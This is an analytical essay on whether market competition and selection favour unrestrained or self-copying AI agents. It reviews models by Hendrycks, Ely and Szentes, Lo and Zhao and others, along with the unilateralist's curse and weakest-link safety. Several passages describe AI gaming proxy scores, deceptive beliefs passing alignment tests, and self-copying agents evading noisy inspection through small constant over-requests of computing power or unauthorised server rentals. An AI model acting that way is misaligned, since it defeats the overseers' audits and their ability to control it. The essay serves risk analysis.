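The other possible source of advantage is having more options. EJT points out that a caring AI needn't follow rigid rules. It could lie when lying would help people, just as a selfish AI could lie when lying would help itself. If so, any agent without fixed limits has the advantage, whatever its motives. Hendrycks's side-constraint mechanism then selects against restraint, but doesn't by itself select for or against kindness or obedience to the deployer.

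### Copying the hundredth firm, or losing to it

Less restrained AI can spread from a single deployer in two ways. Rivals can imitate that deployer, or it can grow until it holds most of the market. Hendrycks does not separate these, and one of his examples contains both. Google's Chrome browser grew by winning users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost users. Microsoft then copied Chrome by building its Edge browser on the same underlying technology, and in 2022 it retired Internet Explorer in favour of Edge.

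The other ninety-nine firms can imitate the hundredth only if they see that it is doing better and correctly guess why. If it gained its advantage by dropping a manager's sign-off, they can probably find out and quickly do the same. If its agent steals prices, the firm will try hard to hide it, and a rival who finds out may call the police instead of copying. Imitation should therefore spread lawful loosening of controls more easily than secret crime. But a rival could still reproduce the crime unknowingly, by telling its own agent to match the hundredth firm's costs and not asking how.

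Imitation also depends on the profit arriving before the harm. Suppose one firm in a hundred starts with looser settings, and the number doubles every six months. A serious accident in the second month would look like that firm's mistake. But if the first serious accident came after three years, sixty-four firms would already have loosened their settings, and each would have to give up some profit to tighten them again.

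A firm with less restrained AI can outgrow its rivals even if nobody notices or copies its advantage. It makes a little more money, reinvests it and gradually takes customers from the others. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* imagines two future states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure. The other spends less on its citizens and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful and might eventually take over the first, without either state copying the other. But the scenario leaves out paying customers, on whom the case for obedience mostly depends.

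This route needs a *durable* advantage because compounding takes time. Delayed harm helps here too, though mainly by giving the firm time to grow large enough to survive it.

A small experiment shows how quickly one agent's descendants can fill a market. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and had them answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Agents earned 100 units of currency per answer. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they produced. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one that received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

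Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market with fines, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for text. The second market put no price on inaccuracy, but working through a sum takes text. An average agent started out using about 309 tokens per question and losing around 209 units a round, which would have bankrupted it in the fifth round, while agents that guessed survived. The agents didn't know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, so they couldn't have been scheming.

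In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for text, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. That never happened in the control runs, where the experimenters replaced agents at random. So one founder can be enough to take over a market, at least when it starts with a twentieth of that market and its competitors go bankrupt within a handful of rounds. Most firms face weaker competitive pressure than this. The trait that collapsed was accuracy, not restraint, and accuracy rose in the other market. Still, Pilgrim and colleagues establish that a payment rule can drive out a useful trait that nobody meant to discourage. Getting a manager's approval takes time and rarely produces anything a customer can see, so it looks vulnerable in the same way.

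### Five percentage points a year

Suppose the hundredth firm starts with one per cent of the market and grows by 15 per cent a year, while the others grow by 10 per cent. The ratio of its business to everyone else's after *t* years is

(1/99) × (1.15/1.10)ᵗ

The firm has about 1.6 per cent of the market after ten years, 10 per cent after about 54 years, and half after about 103. The takeover is so slow that many things could interrupt it.

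Now let the firm have one bad accident in year 20, which destroys part of its business and leaves its rivals unharmed.

| Year | No accident | Accident destroys half | Accident destroys nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 8.5% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 46% | 30% | 8% |

Losing half its business sets the firm back by nearly 16 years. Losing nine-tenths sets it back by about 52 years, and it needs more than 30 years to recover its original one per cent share. If the firm goes bankrupt, it can no longer spread its approach by growing, although rivals may have copied it by then.

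Repeated accidents have a less obvious effect. In a rule that Lo and Zhao take from earlier evolutionary work, the type that wins in the long run is the one with the higher average *logarithm* of growth. Say the firm has a fixed chance *a* each year of an accident that halves its business. It outgrows its rivals in the long run only if

ln 1.15 − *a* ln 2 > ln 1.10

This holds only when *a* is below about 6.4 per cent, or one accident every 16 years. At eight per cent, the firm's expected growth is 10.4 per cent a year, still above its rivals' 10 per cent. But a few lucky histories with hardly any accidents raise that average. In a typical history the firm slowly falls behind its rivals, so a manager who looks only at expected growth will choose the wrong strategy.

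If many firms have copied the settings and their accidents happen independently, the lucky firms make up for the unlucky ones, and the group as a whole does grow by about 10.4 per cent. An accident rate that would stop one reckless firm may therefore not stop recklessness once fifty firms have adopted it. But if all fifty run the same model with the same flaw, they may all have the accident in the same week, and the harsher rule then applies to the whole group.

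Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider an extreme case of shared risk. Their hypothetical environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of rounds and following a rule of conduct in the other 20 per cent. Every copy of an agent faces the same round, and a copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no successors. Agents that always finish the task do well until the first round that rewards following the rule, which wipes them all out. They have only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds. The type that grows fastest in the long run follows the rule in a fifth of its copies and puts the task first in the rest. Even under these harsh conditions, selection doesn't produce agents that always follow the rule. Brennan and colleagues find that full compliance wins only in situations where people never reward breaking the rule.

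Hendrycks reasonably argues that the timetable could be shorter, because the pace of evolution depends on the length of a generation and AI generations may be short. If the five-point advantage applied to every monthly update instead of every year, the firm would reach half the market in under nine years. He imagines systems that rewrite themselves far more often than monthly. But the accidents might also come faster, since an agent that takes more actions per month has more chances to take a disastrous one.

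### Cowen's request for a model

Calculations like these assume a growth advantage that still needs explaining. Cowen made roughly this complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a Marginal Revolution post responding to Hendrycks's paper. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and Cowen could not see how a chain of verbal arguments supported such a figure. He asked why there was no formal model, given how many exist in economics and evolutionary biology.

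Cowen suggests that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He allows that some people may want a ruthless assistant, but says most don't look for ruthlessness when they hire. He also thinks people could apply principal-agent contracts to AI. In these contracts, someone who can't watch a worker all day ties the worker's reward to results. Depending on how the AI responds to risk, people might get ideal work or some shirking, and if an AI shirked completely, they would stop investing in it.

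Good contracts help less than they seem to, because a contract protects the person who writes it. If the hundredth firm rewards its agent for low costs and never asks about methods, the contract may work perfectly for the firm while its supplier loses its secrets. A good contract makes an agent obey its principal, and a reckless principal can write one too.

Economists have since built models of the kind Cowen wanted, among them Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, who study how a rare self-copying machine could take over. Lo and Zhao come closest to his first ingredient. In their model, copies of an AI system can put all their resources into making more copies, or sacrifice a fraction *c* to do something useful for people. People try to reward the useful copies with extra resources, worth a fraction *B* of a copy's normal output. They direct a reward to a useful copy with probability *s* and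 to a useless one with probability 1 − *s*. Selection favours fully helpful systems if

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

Suppose being helpful uses up a fifth of a copy's resources, and people reward the copies they judge to be helpful. If they judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, a reward worth a quarter of a copy's normal output is enough to offset the loss. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the reward has to equal the copy's entire normal output. If they are only guessing, no reward works, because helpful and unhelpful copies receive the same amount on average and only the helpful ones lose resources. Cowen's customers can therefore select for AI that serves them only if they can identify it.

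People can also favour helpful systems by rescuing them after a shared failure, such as a fault in the AI model that all the copies run on, but this incentive is weaker. If such failures occur in one development cycle out of fifty and the penalty for being helpful is again a fifth, rescue alone sustains helpful behaviour in at most a tenth of cases. Once systems can restore themselves well enough, rescue sustains it in none. This part of the model gives some support to Hendrycks, who argued that AI would have less reason to cooperate with people as it came to need them less.

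Lo and Zhao add that somebody has to pay for this checking. If everyone benefits equally from better AI, each person does best by leaving the checking to others, so it dies out. A firm still has good reason of its own to test whether its purchasing agent follows orders, but much less reason to test whether the agent steals from suppliers. The first ingredient in Cowen's recipe is therefore a decent answer to the fear that disobedient AI will spread through the market, but a poor one to the fear that unrestrained AI will.

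## An economic model in which a rare self-copying machine takes over

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy with self-copying machines and ask whether market prices would keep those machines working for people. Unlike the AI in Hendrycks's argument, these machines don't compete with humans directly. People own them, pay for their electricity and can unplug them. The firms are all alike and seek only profit, so none is more reckless than the rest.

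### One copy each

The economy contains hardware, electricity and a consumption good, which stands for everything people want. A machine is one unit of hardware with software installed, and it lasts one round of production. The firm chooses how much electricity the machine gets, and the software then divides the output. A machine of type *h* makes *h* copies of itself, software included, before it makes any consumption goods. If *h* is 1.01, a hundred machines make 101 copies. Ely and Szentes have in mind both robots that build robots and AI that helps train more AI.

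The efficient type is *h* = 1. A machine that makes less than one copy leaves the economy short of hardware for the next round, and a machine that makes more than one uses up output that people could have consumed.

The figures below illustrate Ely and Szentes's results but are not theirs, as they give no numerical examples. Suppose the economy has 1,000 units of electricity, and a machine that receives *e* units makes 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output. People consume the most when there are 1,000 machines. Each machine then gets one unit of electricity and makes two units of output, one copy of itself and one consumption good, so people consume 1,000 goods a round. With 3,000 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and makes one unit of output, which is just enough to replace itself and leaves nothing for people to consume.

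Ely and Szentes look for equilibria, which are sets of prices at which every market clears and no firm could earn more by acting differently. They then test each equilibrium with a criterion from biology. Suppose a copying error alters the software on a few machines, too few to affect any price. The equilibrium is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every possible error, the altered machines die out or remain negligible in number. It is unstable if some altered type would multiply faster than the ordinary machines, which biologists call an *invasion*. In equilibrium an ordinary machine leaves exactly one copy, so an invader needs a growth factor above one per generation.

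### When buyers can read the software

In the first case, machines are transparent. Buyers know each machine's type, and each type has its own price.

In the example, a unit of electricity and a consumption good both cost 1. Suppose an error produces a machine with *h* = 1.5. With one unit of electricity, the machine makes one and a half copies of itself and half a consumption good. If the copies sell for nothing, the firm spends 1 on electricity and earns 0.5, so it does better to leave the machine unplugged, and the type disappears. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient equilibrium is stable when every type that makes more than one copy has a price of zero and every other type has a price of 1.

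Transparency doesn't guarantee those prices. If all types cost 1 instead, the firm pays 1 for the machine and 1 for the electricity, earns 1.5 from the copies and 0.5 from the goods, and breaks even. It has no reason to unplug the machine, so the altered type multiplies by 1.5 every round. These prices also form an efficient but unstable equilibrium. To stop the altered type from spreading, buyers who can see what a machine will do must also refuse to pay for the extra copies.

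### When every machine looks alike

In the second case nobody can tell one type from another, so all machines sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. A machine with *h* = 1.01 now leaves 1.01 copies per generation while the others leave one. If this type starts as one machine in a million, it reaches one in a hundred after about 930 generations.

If a machine and a consumption good sell for the same price, the firm that owns the self-copying machine loses nothing when the machine makes another copy instead of a good. The argument that buyers select for obedience relies on customers dropping a system that fails them, but here no individual customer has anything to complain about. Consumers as a whole bear the loss, and only once the self-copying machines have become common.

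The opaque economy has a second equilibrium, corresponding to the 3,000 machines in the example, in which machines make only machines. This one is stable because each machine gets only enough electricity to make one unit of output. Even software that would use four units to copy itself can make only one copy, so no altered type can outgrow the rest.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The economy in the model ends up very far from such an outcome, because it uses all its electricity on machines that make machines.

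### When buyers can nearly tell them apart

The third case is the most realistic. Before buying a machine, a firm sees a reading of how many copies the seller's machine made. The reading equals the true number plus a small random error between −*a* and *a*. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading falls between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Since every machine in the equilibrium is ordinary, buyers have no reason to doubt a reading in that range.

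An invader with *h* slightly above one gives itself away only if its reading exceeds 1 + *a*. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. The invader then passes with probability *G*(1 + *a* − *h*). To be as hard on it as possible, suppose buyers destroy all its copies whenever the reading is too high, and treat them as ordinary otherwise. Its growth factor is

*h* · *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

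Gentler buyers could only let it grow faster, so this is a lower bound. At *h* = 1 it equals exactly one. Whether an invasion is possible depends on what happens to the bound as *h* rises a little, and its slope is

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* · *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

Here *g* is the density of the error, which measures how much probability lies close to each value. At *h* = 1 the slope is 1 − *g*(*a*). Ely and Szentes assume the density is continuous. It is zero outside the range, so it must also fall to zero at the edge, which makes *g*(*a*) zero and the slope 1. Some type slightly above one therefore has a growth factor greater than one. This is true for any nonzero *a*, however small. The machines-only equilibrium is again the only stable one.

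For example, suppose the error has a triangular distribution, with density highest at zero and falling linearly to zero at −*a* and *a*. A machine that makes *d* extra copies then fails inspection with probability *d*²/(2*a*²), if *d* is at most *a*. Halving *d* halves the machine's advantage but cuts its risk of failing to a quarter, so the advantage outweighs the risk when *d* is small enough.

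With *a* = 0.1, a machine with *h* = 1.01 fails one inspection in 200. Its growth factor is at least 1.005, and its share rises from one in a million to one in a hundred in about 1,900 generations. With *a* = 0.01, the largest growth factor the bound guarantees for any type is about 1.00005, and the same rise takes about 184,000 generations. If a generation lasts a day, the rise takes about five years in the first case and five centuries in the second. The theorem holds at any precision, but readings ten times more precise can make the guaranteed growth a hundred times slower.

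In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) finds a related effect in simulated populations of AI models. Each belief in the simulation has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value. Because selection acts on the score, deceptive beliefs can become established throughout a population after repeated testing.

### The edge of the noise

The proof depends heavily on the error's density falling to zero at the edge of its range. If the error is uniform, so that every value between −*a* and *a* is equally likely, the density is 1/(2*a*) right up to the edge. The slope at *h* = 1 is then 1 − 1/(2*a*), which is negative whenever *a* is below 0.5. Halving the number of extra copies now halves both the risk and the advantage, so an invader gains nothing by being only slightly different.

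The lower bounds on growth for the two kinds of error, with *a* = 0.1, are:

| Copies per machine | Triangular error | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 1.0037 | 0.9799 |
| 1.01 | 1.0050 | 0.9595 |
| 1.02 | 0.9996 | 0.9180 |
| 1.05 | 0.9188 | 0.7875 |

The bound shows that machines producing up to nearly two per cent too many copies can invade when the error has a triangular distribution, but it doesn't show that any such machines can invade when the distribution is uniform.

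That doesn't prove the efficient economy is stable. If buyers destroyed every suspicious batch, the invader's growth factor would equal the bound and the invader would die out. But the model doesn't require buyers to do this. They might pay less for suspicious machines, or run some of them anyway, and the invader could still grow.

Errors with no limit, such as those that follow a bell curve, lead to the opposite extreme. An ordinary machine could produce any reading, so buyers never reject a machine, and the invader grows as quickly as if the machines were opaque, even if the errors are nearly always tiny. Real buyers probably wouldn't behave this way. If an inspector's gauge is normally accurate to a thousandth and it shows 1.5, the inspector will suspect the machine. The buyers in the model don't, because they are certain that every machine is ordinary until a reading makes that impossible.

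Buyers who allowed for rare invaders could do much better. Suppose the error is again triangular, with *a* = 0.1, and buyers set a stricter limit that rejects two per cent of ordinary machines. A machine that makes one per cent more copies than the ordinary type will be rejected about 4.5 per cent of the time. It gains one per cent from the extra copies but loses about 2.5 per cent from the extra rejections, so its share shrinks. Ordinary machines would have to make about two per cent more copies to replace the rejects, which seems a small sacrifice to avoid a takeover.

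No firm has a reason to adopt the stricter limit, because nearly all the machines it would reject are good and the benefit of keeping invaders rare goes to everyone. Lo and Zhao found the same problem with people checking whether AI is helpful. A regulator could impose the limit, but the model doesn't include one.

Ely and Szentes seem to contradict Lo and Zhao's conclusion that imperfect judgement can be good enough, but the two models make different assumptions about detection. Lo and Zhao assume that people judge every copy with the same accuracy, so a lineage with a few more useless copies loses rewards in proportion. In Ely and Szentes's model, the difference between the invader and an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily small, and as that difference shrinks, the invader's risk of discovery can fall faster than its advantage.

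Real AI could behave either way. If an agent sometimes rents a server without permission, each rental leaves a record that an auditor could find, and renting half as often should roughly halve the risk of being caught. If it always asks for one per cent more computing power than the job needs, no single request looks wrong, because the excess is easily mistaken for ordinary variation between jobs. The theorem is therefore more worrying for small, constant over-requests than for occasional unauthorised rentals.

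### Contracts, prices and machines that inspect each other

Cowen responded to a draft of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, where he welcomed finally having a model and suggested several changes. One was to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. That would limit the number of machines, as the fixed electricity supply already does. But invaders would presumably face the same rising costs as ordinary machines, so it isn't obvious why this would protect the ordinary ones. He also suggested having mutants reproduce at the expense of other machines rather than humans. This might help more, since the owners of those machines could notice their losses.

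Cowen again suggested contracts, because he read the draft as saying that people could only destroy the mutants they detected. But a machine in this model doesn't respond to incentives. Its type is a fixed number, and no contract can change how many copies its software tries to make. Prices affect the machine only by changing how much electricity a firm gives it.

Prices can have more influence on an AI that responds to incentives. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that care partly about their firm's profit and partly about a proxy score, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. When agents divert more computing power to the score, less useful AI is available, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which draws the agents back towards real work.

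A second effect instead encourages diversion. Diversion raises the risk of an accident that would reduce every firm's income but not the agents' scores. The greater that risk, the less an agent expects to gain from useful work, and the more it diverts. With both effects, the same economy can have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. When Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, their central answers gave a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion. Pinter treats this exercise as exploratory, and it is weak evidence about real AI.

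Pinter, who cites a 2025 version of Ely and Szentes's paper, keeps the agents' objectives fixed, while Ely and Szentes let selection change which type of machine is common. The two results are compatible. Prices can discipline agents that care about profit, but this discipline would weaken over time if agents that cared less about profit made more copies of themselves. Pinter's results on verification are also relevant to the rejected machines. If every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and partly undo the benefit, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off.

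The machines might also inspect one another. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulates farms run by a language model, each following a short constitution. Some farms grow hops and others barley, and they have to trade to make beer. Each farm sends some of the beer to humans and uses the rest to expand. Humans set the original constitutions but have no control afterwards. This economy is transparent, at least to the farms, because each can read its partner's constitution before agreeing to trade.

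Farms that shared their beer with humans soon lost out to farms that kept more for expansion. Farms that also refused to trade with selfish partners lasted longer, but sharing eventually collapsed there too. The most durable constitution required farms to share and to exclude others only when enough farms were doing the same. As with Ely and Szentes's transparent machines, seeing selfishness wasn't enough; somebody also had to make it unprofitable. Chassang points out that designers can choose whether an AI's preferences are visible, a choice that was never available for animals.

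### No reckless buyer required

The breeding argument didn't settle whether self-copying agents could outgrow the supervised agents around them. Ely and Szentes give conditions under which they could, and those conditions don't include a risk-tolerant deployer. A self-copying agent can arise from a copying error in a perfectly careful firm. It spreads because buyers can't tell it from the ordinary type and because its software controls how many copies to make.

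That last condition is hard to meet, because developers still decide whether to copy most AI models. An ordinary chatbot therefore can't invade in this way. The economic model fits the hundredth firm much better once its purchasing agent starts creating helpers and renting servers for them. If the agent creates one per cent more helpers than the work requires, the difference will be barely visible in the firm's accounts.

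The theorem also leaves open how fast a takeover would be. Ely and Szentes show that a rare type can upset the efficient equilibrium and that only the machines-only equilibrium resists every such type, but they don't trace the path from one to the other. Somebody would presumably notice as consumption fell, but nobody in the model can ban a machine or sue its owner. The model also leaves out accidents caused by machines, which might reveal or destroy an invader, and differences in buyers' tastes.

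One firm willing to run suspicious machines could make a large difference, especially where the market would otherwise have stopped the invasion. Suppose error is uniform with *a* = 0.1, and all hundred firms destroy any machine with a suspicious reading. An invader with *h* = 1.01 fails inspection five per cent of the time, and its numbers fall by about four per cent per generation. If the hundredth firm instead runs the machines that the others reject, perhaps because they are cheap, it can take every reject while invaders are rare. None of the invaders' copies are then destroyed, and their numbers rise by one per cent per generation. If the firms are the same size and prices don't change, that growth continues until invaders make up about a fifth of all machines, when the hundredth firm has no room for more rejects.

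## The case that one deployer can do the harm without winning the market

An invader that has to multiply until it makes up a fifth of all machines gives everybody else time to react. The claim that one deployer can do the harm doesn't depend on such growth. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia, which then had virtually no wild ones. He expected them to provide some hunting and do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, but Austin's were enough to cause the damage.

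If one deployment can be catastrophic, it hardly matters what the average customer wants. Even if Boudry and Friederich are completely right, and obedient, well-supervised systems end up doing 99.9 per cent of the world's AI work, the disaster could still come from the other 0.1 per cent.

Philosophers and economists have studied closely whether somebody would run such a system, and their case that somebody would is fairly strong.

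### The most optimistic estimate decides

Bostrom and colleagues argue that when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the one who acts is usually somebody who has overestimated its value. They call this the *unilateralist's curse* and compare it to an auction, where the winner is usually somebody who guessed too high about what the item is worth, and so overpays. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the world cools by almost a degree.

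Their model is simple. Let *V* be the true value to everybody of deploying an unsupervised system, so that a negative *V* means the deployment does more harm than good. Each of *N* firms estimates *V* with some random error and deploys if its estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one firm deploys is

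1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A firm deploys only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one firm deploys is about 50 per cent with four firms, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

These firms all want what is best for everyone, and each is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. If ten firms averaged their estimates, they would usually get quite close to −1, and a larger group would get closer still. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further from −1 in a larger group. It averages about +0.5 among ten firms and about +1.5 among a hundred.

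The curse is milder when someone can undo the action. A firm that switches off its agent at the first sign of trouble has lost some money and perhaps some goodwill with its suppliers. But Bostrom and colleagues note that even then, the damage may occur before anybody notices the problem.

The same logic works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. A treaty that needs every signatory's approval will fail if the most pessimistic government refuses. An obvious remedy is to ban some kind of reckless deployment, but if the ban takes effect only once every state has ratified it, a single government can veto it. Until that government agrees, any single deployer can do what the ban was meant to prevent.

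### Deployers with different appetites for risk

Real deployers don't all have the same threshold for deploying. A firm shielded from the losses it causes may deploy even when it expects the world as a whole to lose.

Suppose nine of ten firms are cautious and deploy only if their estimate is above 1, while the tenth deploys whenever its estimate is above −1. If the true value is −1, each cautious firm has about a 2 per cent chance of deploying and the tenth has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the ten deploys is about 59 per cent. If all ten firms used the group's average threshold of 0.8, the chance would be only 31 per cent.

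The same thing happens with the hundred firms, where an independent 1 per cent chance each gave a 63 per cent chance that at least one would remove supervision. If one firm instead has a 50 per cent chance, and the other ninety-nine are careful enough to keep the average at 1 per cent, the chance that at least one removes supervision rises to about 70 per cent. If one firm is certain to remove it and the rest never would, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance is 100 per cent. For a given average, the chance is lowest when all the firms are alike. A survey showing that buyers are cautious on average therefore gives only a minimum for the chance that one of them removes supervision, and only if they decide independently.

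War could create particularly large differences in how much risk deployers accept. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that states and armed groups in smaller conflicts might rush capable agents into military command, logistics or intelligence with less concern for safety, especially if moving first brings an advantage. Such wars are often long, which makes delay damaging, and they may attract less international oversight. This argument assumes that the people fighting fear defeat more than losing control of their AI. They might instead become more careful, since an unreliable system could lose them the war, and the paper treats this as a question that can be tested.

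Fear of catastrophe can also push careful people into acting first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If a competitor believes its own system is safer than its rival's, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the less it needs to gain before it launches, because launching first keeps out a rival it considers more dangerous.

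The paper presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action is equally good or bad whoever takes it, and that the trouble comes from random error in judging it. In the race, it matters who launches, and a competitor that trusts itself more than its rival could rush even if it judged the dangers perfectly. Both problems can occur together, as they did for the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

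The model does not cover malice. A deployer who wants mass death is attracted by a negative *V*, and in the ten-firm example would act whenever their estimate was *below* zero, which happens 84 per cent of the time. Better information makes this worse, because a careful published study of a system's dangers should discourage firms that had misjudged it but also shows a malicious reader what to use.

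### Shared suppliers and shared mistakes

The formula for "at least one" greatly overstates the danger when all hundred firms rent from one developer that enforces supervision. Having a few developers instead of one changes this only slightly. If four developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of letting customers switch supervision off, the chance that at least one does is about 4 per cent.

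Firms read the same safety reports and run the same tests, so they will often make the same errors. In the example with ten firms and a true value of −1, if half the variation in each firm's error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one deploys falls from 82 per cent to about 54 per cent. If they share the whole error, it falls to 16 per cent, the same as for a single firm.

On average, about 1.6 of the ten firms deploy in each of the three cases. Shared errors make the firms' decisions more alike, so usually none deploy and occasionally all ten do. If one reckless deployment is enough for a catastrophe, this helps, because there are more times when no firm deploys, and when all ten do, the other nine can't make things much worse. But if each deployment adds to the damage, a shared mistake can cause the damage of all ten at once.

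People also learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to use, considers the same formula for many AI subsystems that might each cause a disaster alone. It rejects the formula partly because developers may notice a failed attempt and respond. In the simplest case, they shut everything down the first time they catch an attempt, so a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before they catch one.

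This can change the answer enormously. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding and an 80 per cent chance of being caught, and otherwise fizzles out without anyone noticing. By the simple formula, a hundred attempts are over 99 per cent likely to include a success. If the first one caught ends the whole series, the chance of a catastrophe is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80)

or about 6 per cent, however many attempts there might have been. A developer can do this with systems on its own servers. In a market, somebody would have to recognise the first near miss as a warning and have the power to stop all the other deployers.

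### Walls around a city

The harm claim treats safety as something that the least careful person can ruin for everyone. Economists have a name for this. In Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can combine into a shared good. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains them with the walls of a city:

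- *Total effort*: the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of everyone's work.
- *Weakest link*: the wall is only as good as its lowest point, so the smallest effort decides.
- *Best shot*: the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so the largest effort decides.

The risk can vary greatly with how safety depends on each firm's effort. Suppose the chance that a shared safety system fails is *e*⁻ˣ, where *x* is the effort that counts, and each unit of effort costs a firm 1. Ninety-nine firms value safety at 100 and the hundredth values it at 2. (These figures are illustrative, not Varian's.) A firm working alone would stop once the chance of failure fell to 1 divided by the value it places on safety. If safety depends on total effort or the best shot, the careful firms reduce the chance of failure to 1 per cent. If it depends on the weakest link, the chance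 is 50 per cent with the same firms and the same valuations.

In a weakest-link system, careful firms can see that taking more precautions than the least careful firm achieves nothing, so they take no more than it does. Recklessness can therefore spread even if it brings nobody any profit, a possibility the arguments about competition leave out. This effect should be weaker in practice, because firms also take precautions to protect themselves.

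Varian finds that identical firms would voluntarily make exactly the right amount of effort in the weakest-link case. Problems arise when the firms differ. Adding more firms with different costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because it becomes more likely that one of them finds care very expensive, but it makes a total-effort system more reliable.

This also separates two complaints about AI safety that people often make together, that developers will free ride and that one of them will be reckless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies and countries will free ride, each leaving safety to the others. Free riding makes sense only if somebody else's effort can replace yours. In a weakest-link system it can't, because everyone is only as safe as the least careful member makes them. Hirshleifer therefore expected less free riding there, and suggested that this helps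 explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot ones. In the weakest-link case, the ordinary company tempted to cut corners is therefore less of a worry than the unusual one that barely cares whether a disaster happens.

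AI safety can be more than one kind of public good, depending on the harm. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health, which include examples of all three kinds. Carbon cuts add up, the eradication of a disease fails if one country keeps harbouring it, and a vaccine needs to be invented only once.

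A *local accident*, such as the hundredth firm's agent emptying the company's account, fits none of the three. It doesn't harm the other firms, because each has its own safeguards. Most AI accidents so far have probably been local, and they don't support the harm claim.

A *cyberattack* is harder to classify. One attacker is enough to start it, and one badly protected company can let the attacker into its customers' systems, which is a weakest-link problem. But a single repair to widely used software can protect everyone who installs it, which is closer to a best-shot problem. The total damage also depends on how many organisations have maintained their own systems. A single attack is therefore likely, but its size depends on these defences as well as the attacker's recklessness.

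A pandemic weapon fits the weakest-link description best. If a hundred people can make one, any one of them can release it even if the other ninety-nine refuse, and it then copies itself. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis asked whether something like this had already happened in ordinary science. One team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory and published the work, although other researchers might have held back. Lewis's phrase for the problem was "one scientist out of 100". Limiting an outbreak, by contrast, takes a best-shot effort to develop a vaccine and then many people willing to use it.

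For *loss of control*, the classification depends on what the first uncontrolled system could do. If it could copy itself faster than anyone could remove it, or quickly disable its opponents, then safety is a weakest-link good, and the least careful deployer determines how safe everyone is. If it would first have to overcome many supervised systems, their combined strength matters as well. People who disagree about whether one reckless deployer is enough often disagree about what that first system could do, even if they agree on how many reckless deployers there will be.

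### Why people might hold back

The simplest reply to the unilateralist's curse is that societies have long lived with it. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. Many cities could afford to spray sulphates into the stratosphere, but one seems very unlikely to do so over the rest of the world's objections. Governments would negotiate first and share their estimates during the talks. Armstrong also thinks that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs, and that entrepreneurs should often try ideas most people consider worthless.

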